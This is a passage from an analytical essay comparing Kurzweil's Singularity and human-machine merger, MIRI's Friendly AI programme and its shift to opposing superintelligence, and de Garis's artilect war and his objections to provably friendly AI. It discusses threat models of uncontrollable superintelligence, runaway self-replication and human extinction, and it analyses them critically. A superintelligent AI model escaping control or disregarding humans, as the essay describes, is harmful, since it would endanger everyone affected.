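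Vinge's point about competition is also a problem for Friendly AI. If Friendly AI takes longer to build than ordinary AI, somebody less careful may finish first. In its early years, the institute hoped to avoid this by building Friendly AI before anyone else built ordinary AI.

### Three schools of the Singularity

In 2007 Yudkowsky divided talk about the Singularity into three schools. Each has a moderate core claim and a much stronger version:

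| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Main advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological progress speeds up, so the future will bring more change than people expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds beyond the human level will make the future stranger than better gadgets could | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point | Vinge |
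| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can create still more intelligent ones | The process runs away quickly, until it reaches superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims fit together well, and Vinge's essay contains all of them. He projects a trend in computer hardware, describes a point beyond which we can't predict the future, and quotes Good on the intelligence explosion. The strong claims conflict, because anyone who extends a smooth curve to 2099 is predicting events beyond that point, and an intelligence explosion would break the curve.

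Yudkowsky had himself moved from Vinge's school to the intelligence explosion school. In the Principles, he placed the "final heart of the Singularity" in Vinge's idea that the world will pass beyond human understanding. But if nothing about the world after superintelligence is predictable, nobody can design a machine to be good for it. Friendly AI makes sense only if programmers can predict something about what a superintelligence will want, even if they cannot predict what it will do. The idea of an intelligence explosion allows for this, and gives programmers a reason to choose the machine's goals before it starts to improve itself.

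### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The institute's founder had planned to cause an intelligence explosion by 2010. About ten years after he made that plan, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

In 2013, after its aim had changed, the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky writes on his website that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when he helped found the institute and has since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He says his own work has little to do with Moore's law, and advises readers to "forget the word".

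Other people kept "Singularitarian" and used it more loosely. Kurzweil calls himself one but defines the word his own way, and some writers apply it to anyone who predicts a Singularity, which is roughly how Mark Plus first used it. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, the writer says the word is on his business card and that he uses it for a set of views about AGI. Yudkowsky once suggested, perhaps as a joke, that people who still used the activist meaning should call themselves "elder Singularitarians".

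MIRI now opposes anyone building superintelligence under present conditions. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call for an international agreement to stop the work. This reverses Yudkowsky's earlier principle of Nonsuppression, in which he compared suppressing technologies to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He once thought a ban would leave the most dangerous technology to the least responsible people, but he now thinks that even responsible people would lose control of it, so it matters much less who builds it first.

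Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to keep the future for humans alone. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, they sympathize with readers who think of future machines as humanity's children and would hate to see people enslave them. They argue that these readers should also want to back off from superintelligence "for the foreseeable future", because this is the best way to make the distant future good for non-human minds as well as human ones.

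That argument will not persuade someone who values superhuman intelligence regardless of what it does. A machine that covered the galaxies in molecular smiley faces would have all the processing power de Garis wants and would still be an artilect by his definition. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider its universe a waste even if no human had ever lived there.

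## Kurzweil's Singularity and the merger of humans with machines

Kurzweil popularised the Singularity but also changed what the word means. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines it as a future period when technology changes so fast that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". Vinge's Singularity begins when minds more intelligent than people arrive. Kurzweil expects such minds too, but his definition mentions only the speed and depth of the change.

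Kurzweil also loosened the meaning of "Singularitarian", which Yudkowsky had reserved for people who work to bring the Singularity about. Kurzweil uses it for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, even if they do nothing about it. Under his definition, a Terran who accepted his forecast, thought it over in horror and campaigned to stop it would be a Singularitarian.

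Tucker's *The Singularity and Human Destiny* introduced a set of articles on Kurzweil in a 2006 issue of *The Futurist*. In one, Kurzweil's doctor, Terry Grossman, reported that Kurzweil took more than 200 supplement pills a day. The two men had written a book of health advice for readers who hope to live until the Singularity.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier, so the technology improves exponentially, multiplying by the same factor over each equal period. He compares this to lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1 per cent of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

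The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, contains a simple model with two quantities. V is the speed of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil makes two assumptions:

1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Knowledge grows in proportion to speed, because people use computers to design better ones: dW/dt = c₂V.

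Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so the more knowledge there is, the faster it grows. Dividing both sides by W and integrating gives ln W = c₁c₂t + a constant, and therefore

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t),

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V grows in the same way. Both double every (ln 2)/(c₁c₂) years, however large they have become.

Because the doubling time is fixed, W is finite on every date. To become infinite, it would have to double infinitely many times, which would take forever.

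Some other growth laws reach infinity on a definite date. If dW/dt = W² and W starts at 1, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. These times add up to one unit, so W becomes infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil considers laws of this kind in the appendix but rejects them, because matter and energy seem to be finite and he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine.

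Kurzweil prefers a "double exponential", in which spending on computers also grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. This curve doesn't reach infinity in a finite time either. In its simplest form, W = exp(eᵗ), the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n units of time, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

No point on an exponential curve stands out mathematically as the Singularity, because every stretch of the curve has the same shape. Kurzweil says that growth rates will stay finite and that the change will look like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds. Vinge's Singularity, by contrast, has a definite beginning, the first superhuman mind, whatever the shape of the curve. Kurzweil often refers to a "knee" where growth turns explosive, but its position depends on the scale of the graph. In 2005 he thought the world was just reaching the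 knee, and in 2024 he wrote that it had entered the steep part in the early 2020s, but either description could apply to any year of exponential growth.

Kurzweil is also more willing than Vinge to describe what comes after the Singularity. He admits that he finds it hard to look beyond that point, but he thinks people can reason abstractly well enough to say something meaningful about what follows.

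### Objections to extending the curve

The historian Michael Bess objects that exponential growth cannot last, and argues in *Appendix L* that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000 would be made by 2014, and the same amount again in the next seven years. If the periods kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's rule does not lead to this result, because if the rate doubles every decade, the third period lasts about four and a half years, and later ones shrink more slowly still. But the rule does lead him to expect about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, and no existing measure of progress could confirm or refute this.

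Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that another then takes its place, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. The price of computing was already falling exponentially before anyone invented the transistor, so he expects it to keep falling when transistors can shrink no further. This is a fair reading of the past century, but it doesn't guarantee that the next replacement will be ready in time. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose work Kurzweil uses for one of his charts, thinks that growth in nature follows an S-shaped curve. If technology does the same, it may grow only about a hundredfold more after reaching the knee of the curve.

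Kurzweil's later figures allow a partial test of the double exponential he fitted to twentieth-century computers in the 2005 appendix. His formula implies that a dollar would buy roughly 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports a factor of about 11,200, which is still a doubling about every sixteen months. In 2005 he believed that the doubling time had fallen to about a year and would keep falling, but it has risen instead. Growth since 2005 has fit a simple exponential well, but not the double exponential.

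He also traces the acceleration back to the origin of life. He plots how long ago events such as the first cells, the printing press and the personal computer happened against the time until the next event. On logarithmic scales the points fall close to a straight line. One objection is that people remember more of the recent past, so recent events crowd together. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists from different sources show the same pattern, but the people who compiled those lists all lived recently too. The chart also cannot show a long gap near the present, because if an event happened a century ago, the next one on the list must have followed within a century.

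Even if computers keep getting faster, speed alone would not make them intelligent. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil agrees that without knowledge of how the brain works "you just have an extremely fast calculator", but argues that this knowledge is also growing exponentially. The neuroscientist David Linden replies that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with understanding it.

The history of sequencing the human genome supports both men's views. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, and sceptics expected the rest to take a century. If output doubled each year, the job would take a little over 13 years, and researchers did finish in about that time. More than twenty years later, biologists are still working out what much of the sequence does.

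Engineers built chatbots that write fluently by training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first having a full account of the brain. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who replied to Kurzweil in Tucker's collection, had predicted that AI would arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. Kurzweil may still be right about when human-level AI will arrive, even though he was wrong about how people would build it.

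### How the merger would happen

Kurzweil expects humans to become superintelligent themselves by joining their minds to machines. Taken together, his two books describe these steps:

1. Computers match human intelligence by 2029.
2. Billions of nanobots, robots a few millionths of a metre across, enter the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with neurons. They create virtual reality from inside the nervous system and add to people's memory and thinking.
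3. In the 2030s, people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. These computers supply extra layers of virtual neurons.
4. The artificial part of each mind keeps growing while the biological part stays the same size, until most human thought is non-biological.

The fourth step follows quickly if the others succeed. Suppose the artificial part starts with the same capacity as the brain and doubles every year. After ten years it has about a thousand times the brain's capacity, and the brain contributes about 0.1 per cent of the whole. Kurzweil now expects the artificial parts to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological ones when the cloud connection arrives, and the whole mind to grow by a factor of many millions by 2045. In 2005 he predicted a factor of "trillions of trillions" by the end of the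 century, which is also de Garis's figure for a handheld artilect.

After that, people would need their biological bodies less and less. In his article in Tucker's collection, Kurzweil predicts that they will back up the patterns of their knowledge, skills and personality, and take on new bodies at will. They could then live for as long as they liked, which he distinguishes from living forever.

A brain and a computer would form one mind only if they could exchange thoughts in great detail. Added capacity alone would leave a person with a very good assistant. Kurzweil points out that neurons work at a few hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, so the brain would be by far the slowest part of the combined mind. Linden also doubts that nanobots could move through the brain, because he thinks the spaces between its cells are too small.

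Kurzweil's plan also has a problem with the order of events, because he expects superhuman AI to help engineers design the brain connections. The first superhuman minds would then be machines, and people would have to live alongside them for some years before anyone could merge with them. Merging could not protect humanity from the first superintelligence, because humans would need its help to merge.

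### Would the result still be human?

Kurzweil writes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". The first of his several reasons is that humans will have built these machines, or built the machines that built them, so he considers them part of a single human-machine civilisation.

If coming from human civilisation is enough to make something human, almost anything people make would count. A factory robot comes from human civilisation, but nobody thinks it is human. If people built an artilect and it killed everyone, it too would have come from human civilisation, so the human species could die out while the civilisation remained human in Kurzweil's sense. Kurzweil does not expect this, and says that the Singularity does not imply the end of biological intelligence, but his argument from origins gives no reason to rule it out.

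Kurzweil strengthened the argument in 2006 by adding that AI would be based, at least in part, on a working model of the human brain. Hall took this to mean that the machines would have human morals and values built in. He called this the wise course but feared that somebody would find a shortcut without that safeguard, since companies were already making decisions with software that none of their managers understood. The developers of today's language models did take a different route, training them on human writing. This gives the models much human material to imitate, but it is a weaker guarantee of human values than a copy of a brain would be.

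Kurzweil also defines humans by what they do, as the species that always tries to extend its physical and mental reach beyond its current limits. By this definition, people who merge with machines are doing something typically human. But trying to exceed limits is only one human trait among many, and a machine could have it without any of the others. The definition also poorly describes people who are content as they are.

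Kurzweil's argument for personal survival is better. He calls himself a "patternist", someone who thinks patterns of information are more fundamental than the matter that carries them. He says the particles in a person's brain and body change within weeks, yet the person continues because the pattern does. If artificial parts replaced neurons one by one and did exactly the same work, it would be hard to say when the person disappeared.

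The merger, however, would also change the pattern. Ordinary turnover of particles leaves the mind much as it was, whereas Kurzweil wants to make the mind millions of times larger. He could compare this to growing up, since adults think very differently from the children they were but are still the same people. The comparison is fair for small additions but less convincing when the original brain supplies only a millionth of the thinking. Goertzel accepts gradual change but worries that a mind that changes too fast in effect dies.

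Kurzweil uses the word "human" in two senses. In his 2006 article he concedes that people will become more machine than human and "less human from a literal standpoint". But he expects the merged minds to have more of the traits he considers best in people, including creativity and emotional intelligence. In a passage that *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, he says that people will be funnier, sexier and better at music.

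Kurzweil offers less to people who refuse to merge with machines. He writes that the superhuman minds will seem to them like devoted servants, and will need only a trivial part of their power to look after unenhanced humans. In an imaginary dialogue in his 2005 book, George, a machine from 2048, explains this to a woman named Molly. She worries that George will keep her "happy and in the dark". He assures her that she can understand what he is doing if she wants to, but she would first have to be enhanced. Kurzweil adds that he expects the new minds to have great respect for their biological heritage, but this is a hope about their motives that the law of accelerating returns does not support.

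### The six epochs

Kurzweil places the merger in a six-epoch history of the universe. In each epoch, more complex ways to store and process information grow out of those of the previous one.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software |
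| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Minds that combine brains and machines |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe |

DNA produced animals with brains, and human brains, helped by thumbs, produced technology. According to Kurzweil, humanity is still in the fourth epoch and will reach the fifth when a computer passes the Turing test, in which judges chat by text with a machine and with people and try to identify the machine.

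In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter to compute as efficiently as physics allows. In 2024 he called such matter "computronium". He thinks the expansion would soon reach the speed of light and might find a way round that limit, perhaps through wormholes, which are shortcuts in space. Without a shortcut, crossing the galaxy would take about 100,000 years. By the end, the universe's "dumb" matter has become intelligent, which he calls the universe's destiny.

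A reader who saw only this passage could easily mistake Kurzweil for a Cosmist. Like de Garis, he looks forward to godlike intelligence spreading among the stars and thinks mere matter could be put to better use. He differs from de Garis in thinking that humans are probably alone in the universe, so if they fail, it may remain unintelligent.

But Kurzweil never says that people should accept extinction for the sake of this future. He describes the intelligence that will fill the universe as "our intelligence", which began in human brains, and he wants people alive today to become part of it. He also presents the sixth epoch as a prediction rather than a plan of action.

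The practical difference between the two positions depends on the merger. If it fails and the machines expand without people, Kurzweil's sixth epoch would outwardly look the same as the future de Garis's Cosmists want.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil first predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he put the Singularity at 2045 in his 2005 book. In 2024 he kept both dates but changed the emphasis of his definition, and he now describes the Singularity as the event in which people merge with AI and greatly expand their minds. He also wrote with more urgency because he believed the world had moved from the early stages of the transition to its culmination.

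| Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology makes almost any product from cheap materials | 2005 | 2020s | No such machine exists |
| Virtual reality engages all the senses from inside the nervous system | 2006 | 2020s | Headsets provide mainly sight and sound |
| Technology returns Kurzweil to a biological age of 40 | 2009 | 2024 | Did not happen |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 1999 | 2029 | Open; depends on the rules |
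| Medicine adds a year of life for each year that passes | 2024 | 2029 | Open |
| The Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test has held up best. Chatbots already fool many people in short conversations, but he says the rules of his bet on the test with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor are much harder than the usual ones. To pass, a machine would also have to hide some of its abilities, because no human can instantly solve every maths problem.

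Kurzweil notes that AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his prediction of 2029, and it later moved to as early as 2026, which he says put him among the cautious forecasters. The change shows that informed people came to take his date seriously, but it does not prove the date right. Little time remains for the 2026 forecast to come true.

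Kurzweil's forecasts about biology and nanotechnology have been much worse. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports the failed forecast about his biological age and his claim at the 2024 South by Southwest festival that by 2029 a diligent person will gain a full year of life for every year that passes. By his own figures, the highest national life expectancy for women rose from about 35 years to almost 85 over two centuries, or roughly three months per year. Much of that rise came from fewer infant deaths. To meet his forecast, medicine would have to extend life at least four times as fast within five years, and do so for adults.

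Kurzweil's prediction about weight-loss drugs is harder to score. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil predicted it would take five to ten years. Highly effective weight-loss drugs reached the market about eighteen years later, which is closer to Kurzweil's guess than to Watson's, but they work mainly by reducing appetite.

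Kurzweil's merger of humans with machines requires nanobots, or something equally precise, to connect brains to computers. If AI arrives on his schedule but these connections don't, people will spend longer alongside superhuman machines without being able to merge with them.

### Risk and relinquishment

Kurzweil takes the dangers seriously. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would also give people more power to act on their destructive impulses. In 2024 he warned that if humanity fails to meet the challenges ahead, "our very survival is in question". He mentions catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic and machines that copy themselves out of control, though he thinks there are promising ways to reduce these threats.

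Kurzweil proposes giving up a few especially dangerous capabilities while continuing with everything else, which he calls "relinquishment" at the right level. His article for Tucker's collection gives two examples. He and the computer scientist Bill Joy had publicly criticised scientists for putting the genome of the 1918 influenza virus on the web. He also supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild without human control. In addition, he wanted far more spending on defensive technology.

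He considers broader restrictions unethical because they would delay cures for disease and an end to poverty. He argues that few people today would go back to the short and precarious lives of two centuries ago. The sociologist Richard Eckersley, another of the respondents in 2006, doubted that those lives were so miserable and asked why anyone should pursue Kurzweil's future. In Eckersley's surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in technical solutions of this kind. The surveys do not settle whether restrictions are right, since people may reject a sweeping vision and still want the medicines that come with it. But they suggest that many of the people Kurzweil includes in his "we" have not agreed to the future he describes.

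Narrow relinquishment is hardest to apply to AI. Vaccine research can continue if nobody publishes the recipe for a deadly virus, and nanotechnology has many uses that do not require machines to reproduce in the wild. But the most dangerous capability in AI is probably a machine's ability to improve its own design, and Kurzweil relies on that ability to keep progress accelerating once humans can no longer follow it. Relinquishing self-improvement would therefore mean giving up much of the Singularity.

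In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that people could at least try to manage nanotechnology, "but superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". His main advice in his 2005 book is to strengthen values such as liberty and tolerance in society, because he expects AI to develop within society and reflect its values. De Garis also believes that nobody can control a superintelligence, but he concludes that building one means accepting the risk of extinction, while Kurzweil expects to become part of it.

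## Where de Garis and the Singularitarians agree and disagree

De Garis, Kurzweil and the activists around Yudkowsky all think people could build machines this century that are far more intelligent than humans. De Garis and Kurzweil reach that conclusion by extending the trend in computer hardware, and both imagine intelligence spreading from Earth into the universe.

De Garis also writes about "the singularity". In the glossary of his 2001 draft, he puts an asterisk beside the word to show that he did not coin it. His main definition matches Good's intelligence explosion. In another version, the machine simply learns a million times faster than a person. He told one correspondent that an artilect with human intelligence would be a genius an hour later.

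De Garis thinks people can still choose whether to build machines much smarter than themselves, and he wants humanity to be ready to decide when artificial brains threaten to reach that point. Vinge thought competition would keep the work going whatever people decided, and Kurzweil presents the Singularity as the outcome of a trend as old as life.

They also disagree about dates. In 2001 de Garis doubted that machines would reach human intelligence within 50 years, and he did not expect even "interestingly" intelligent ones before 2030. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029. His timetable would still leave enough time for de Garis's artilect war, which requires at least about five years of warning, because it puts sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion might happen too fast for a Terran party to form.

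### An optimist and a pessimist on the BBC

Kurzweil and de Garis both appeared in *Human v2.0*, an hour-long edition of the science series *Horizon* that BBC Two showed on 24 October 2006, according to TheTVDB's *Human v2.0* (2009). The synopsis in the BBC's *Human v2.0* (2006) describes Kurzweil's vision of 2030, when silicon chips enhance people's brains and people will soon be able to download their minds to a hard drive. This vision depends on scientists working out how neurons encode information. De Garis raised the opposite prospect, that ultra-intelligent machines might destroy humanity.

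The Register's *BBC abandons science* (2006) accused the producers of giving up science. Another version of the review, *With Horizon, the BBC abandons science*, calls de Garis a "sock puppet", brought in for balance even though he accepted the programme's basic premise and only thought the result would be bad. The reviewer is right that de Garis accepted the premise. A real opponent would have been someone like Penrose, who doubts that computation alone can produce a mind.

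But the reviewer missed a disagreement that the programme's format also hid. The BBC invited viewers to vote on its website on whose predictions were more convincing. The vote could not show that de Garis, the pessimist, wanted artilects built, or that the optimist was counting on humans to join them. Anyone who knew de Garis only for his warning would probably have taken him for a Terran.

### Merging at different speeds

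Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and so avoid being left behind. In his 2001 draft, de Garis considers eight ways humanity might escape a catastrophe. In the fourth, everyone becomes a cyborg, so no Terrans remain to fight. He calls this "harder to judge". He expects millions or even billions of people to experiment with implants as they see their friends benefit, but others would find the idea repulsive, and rich countries could afford implants sooner than poor ones.

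If everyone began with the same implant and its capacity doubled each year, a person who started ten years late would have about a thousandth of the capacity of someone who had started on time. That ratio would stay the same until growth slowed for those in front.

This is a good objection to the hope that merging will prevent a war, but it does not show that merging would be bad for the people who do it. Kurzweil never assumed that everyone would merge, and he expects superhuman minds to look after those who refuse. De Garis doubts that the people who refuse would accept this. He adds that the behaviour of real cyborgs might frighten some Cosmists into becoming Terrans.

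### The grain of sugar

De Garis has another objection, which would apply even if everyone converted at once. A grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a human brain, he says, so a person who added one to their brain would be an "artilect in human disguise". *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* (de Garis, 2012) raised the factor to a quintillion (10¹⁸) for a cubic millimetre of sand. That much sand contains nearly 10²⁰ atoms. If engineers could make every atom work as a switch, his usual method of counting bit flips would indeed give several quintillion times the brain's rate.

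Kurzweil agrees that the biological share of a merged mind will shrink to almost nothing. He thinks the person survives anyway, because the pattern of their mind continues. Whether that is plausible depends largely on how quickly the mind grows.

If the artificial part starts out equal to the brain and doubles every year, the brain makes up only about a trillionth of the whole after 40 years. De Garis gives the same fraction for the baby whose mother adds a grain of sugar to its brain. But in the gradual case, more than half of each year's mind was already there the year before, and its memories and attachments have had time to spread to the new part. Kurzweil can therefore reasonably say the same person continues from each year to the next.

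The baby receives the whole grain of new circuitry at once, before it has a settled character to pass on. An adult who took the same grain in one afternoon would have a character, but no time to shape the circuitry with it. When the change is this sudden, de Garis may be right that the original person is lost.

De Garis concedes that if change is slower, it would be useful to distinguish cyborgs from artilects during what he calls the "transition phase", when the human and artificial parts might contribute about equally to what a cyborg can do. He thinks the distinction will become insignificant as cyborgs grow. That may be true of their abilities, but it leaves open when, if ever, the original person is gone.

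A person's share of a mind's processing also doesn't measure how much of that person survives. Much of the brain handles vision and movement, which few people would call the core of who they are. The founder of a large company may do only a tiny part of its thinking and still decide what it does. Similarly, a person might survive as a small part of a much larger mind if the rest continued to serve what that person cared about.

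Kurzweil has not shown that it would. If the artificial circuits ran a million times faster than neurons, they would do eleven and a half days of thinking for every second the brain had. A founder whose staff did eleven days of work between one spoken word and the next would soon lose control of the company. In his later timetable, Kurzweil also expects the artificial part to have thousands of times the brain's capacity when people first connect to the cloud. Unless they take up that capacity slowly, their first day would resemble the baby's case more than the gradual one.

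De Garis is close to Kurzweil on uploading. He writes that scanning their brains into computers would make people immortal, and that many would probably choose it for this reason alone. This implies that a person can survive the loss of every neuron, so artificial parts alone are not fatal. He objects to how much is added, and he expects an uploaded mind, too, to be dwarfed by the additions once it starts to expand.

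Some people who work on AI risk also give merging a limited role. A survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, posted by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), lists merging with machines among the most promising medium-term options. Its preferred approaches for the long term are different, such as machines that learn human values. This fits de Garis's concession, because merging helps most while the human part still contributes something. The Singularity Institute did not object to merging as such either. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, includes the possibility of enhancing humans this way among his points of agreement with Goertzel.

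### Five arguments against the Singularity Institute

In an August 2012 essay on the website of *H+ Magazine*, a transhumanist publication, de Garis announced that he had fallen out with the transhumanists. He mainly criticized the Singularity Institute's belief that people could build an AI that would stay friendly to humans however it changed itself. Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Institute, held a version of this belief. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenged scientists to build machines that would provably keep human-friendly values while improving themselves.

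33rd Square, a technology blog, summarised the five arguments in the essay:

1. **The tail wagging the dog.** Humans are not smart enough to anticipate the motives of a creature trillions of trillions of times more intelligent.
2. **Unpredictable complexity.** Machines near the human level will be enormous neural networks. People will find out how one behaves only by running it, and if it is unfriendly, they will find out too late.
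3. **Rejection by Terran politicians.** Politicians will outlaw artilects whatever the Institute promises, so its work is pointless.
4. **Unsafe mutations.** Cosmic rays will damage molecular-scale circuits and may change a friendly machine's goals.
5. **The inevitability of evolutionary engineering.** Builders will use de Garis's own method of random changes and selection, and nobody can predict the results.

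The first argument misunderstands the Institute's plan, which was to give a machine good values before it became superintelligent, not to outguess it afterward. The Institute's researchers expected the machine to protect those values for its own reasons. A loving parent, however intelligent, would refuse a drug that made them stop caring about their children, because the children would be worse off. A machine that wanted people to flourish would likewise have a reason to keep that wish when it rewrote itself.

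This reply leaves two hard problems. Somebody has to give the machine the right wish, and the machine has to make sure it keeps that wish when it rewrites itself. But de Garis's argument also undermines his own hopes. If people cannot anticipate what an artilect will want, they have little reason to expect it to explore the universe or create its own equivalent of Beethoven's Ninth.

De Garis's arguments from complexity and evolutionary engineering are really one argument, his best, which he had already made in 1989. Yudkowsky shared some of the worry. In his chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, he warns that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. The Institute responded by looking for a design that people could understand and check before running it, but de Garis thought no such design would reach human intelligence.

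De Garis was mostly wrong about the method. The engineers who build today's language models calculate which small change to each connection would reduce the network's errors, rather than relying on random mutation. They make those changes and repeat the process an enormous number of times. But they still select for good results without designing the circuits that produce them, and researchers only partly understand how the finished models work. De Garis predicted this better than the Institute did, and it is the point that matters for safety.

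People may learn some of what goes wrong from weaker versions of a machine before it is too late. De Garis's argument is strong evidence that nobody can prove a machine is friendly, but weaker evidence that nobody can reduce the danger.

Cosmic rays are a much smaller problem. Suppose a given bit has a one in a million chance of flipping before the machine next checks it. If the machine keeps three copies and uses the majority value, an error gets through only when at least two copies flip, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. With nine copies, the probability is about 10⁻²⁸. The copies must be far enough apart that one ray cannot hit several of them. Engineers already protect spacecraft computers in similar ways, and they can copy a network exactly without understanding it. Copying does not protect against changes the machine makes on purpose, which are the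 subject of the first argument.

33rd Square considers the argument about politicians by far the weakest. It points out that a ban on human cloning does not prove that nobody will ever clone a human. De Garis has especially little reason to rely on a ban, because he has long argued that military rivalry will keep artilect research going and that Cosmists would evade a ban by working in secret. If the ban failed, people would badly need what the Institute had learned, and if it held, nobody would build artilects and the Cosmists would have wasted their efforts too.

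The blog also replies that an impossible goal is not necessarily pointless, which is right if partial success counts. Research that cut the chance of extinction from 50 to 10 per cent would be worth funding, even though it proved nothing. De Garis calls human extinction the worst calamity in history, so he has as much reason as anyone to want that research.

A person can doubt friendly AI without being a Cosmist. According to The New Atlantis, Aaron Saenz, the main writer for the technology site Singularity Hub, was also sceptical of efforts to make AI friendly. Like de Garis, he compared the idea to Asimov's laws of robotics.

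### Augmented or drowned

De Garis ended his essay by complaining about transhumanists in general. He wrote that they want to augment humanity with better memories and longer lives but do not see that artilects will "drown" it. He suggested that they might find a gigadeath war so horrible that they blot it out.

De Garis's charge of narrowness was fair against people interested only in modest improvements, and Goertzel had made the same complaint when he chose the word "Cosmism". But it does not fit the Singularity Institute. In 2009 its president, Michael Vassar, told Forbes that humans after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish" are today. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported on an Institute conference of some 600 people, where the questions included whether a superintelligence might turn the Earth and everyone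 on it into computing material.

The charge also doesn't fit Kurzweil, who expects human intelligence to grow by factors as large as those de Garis cites and believes people can keep up with machines. De Garis can argue that this hope is unfounded, but not that Kurzweil has failed to consider growth on this scale. De Garis's guess about what transhumanists put out of their minds is also not evidence that they are wrong.

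A blog that reprinted this part of the essay followed it with a reply from Steve Richfield, who said he had once shared de Garis's beliefs. Richfield dismissed the Singularity as a religion whose followers want to create their own God, and thought that anyone who believed in a human-friendly AGI must be too stupid to build one. His complaint about creating a God applies even more strongly to de Garis, who lists building gods among the attractions of Cosmism.

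### Goertzel's disagreement with both sides

Goertzel (2010) rejected a different part of the Institute's case. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he found no clear statement of its argument, so he pieced one together. In his version, an advanced AGI built without a provably friendly design would probably undergo a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman intelligence. The resulting mind would probably not keep humans around, because human values are complex and fragile and most possible minds do not fit well with them. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

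The Institute believed that AGI without a provably friendly design would very likely end the human race. De Garis believes that nobody can provide such a design. Together, these claims imply that building AGI will very likely end the human race. Neither de Garis nor Goertzel reaches that conclusion, because de Garis says only that artilects might exterminate people and Goertzel rejects the Institute's claim.

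Goertzel has argued with de Garis for years and included conversations with him in the collection *Between Ape and Artilect*. They debated the artilect war on Future Day 2026, with Adam Ford as moderator. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Ben Goertzel responds* (2026), they were to discuss whether the war is inevitable and whether humanity should accept becoming the "number two" species. Goertzel also discussed whether a superintelligence would treat people with indifference or compassion.

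That question is central to whether humans would survive, because artilects could kill humans without being hostile to them, as people usually do with ants. It matters less for the war, because de Garis expects the Terrans to attack before artilects exist, based on what they believe artilects would do. People could therefore fight over whether to build a superintelligence even if it would have been compassionate.

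### Does de Garis now recommend merging?

One notice suggests that de Garis now accepts Kurzweil's answer. In *Hugo de Garis — AI, Species Dominance and Our Cybernetic Future*, Ford asks how people might stay relevant as AI takes over economically useful work, and reports de Garis's advice as "Merge with the machines". The notice is undated, so it does not show when he might have changed his mind.

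De Garis may not have changed his mind. In 2001 he called it naive to think that merging would prevent the war, whereas Ford was asking how people could avoid becoming useless. De Garis could recommend implants for that purpose and still expect Terrans to attack the people who have them. He already thought in 2001 that many people would want to become cyborgs.

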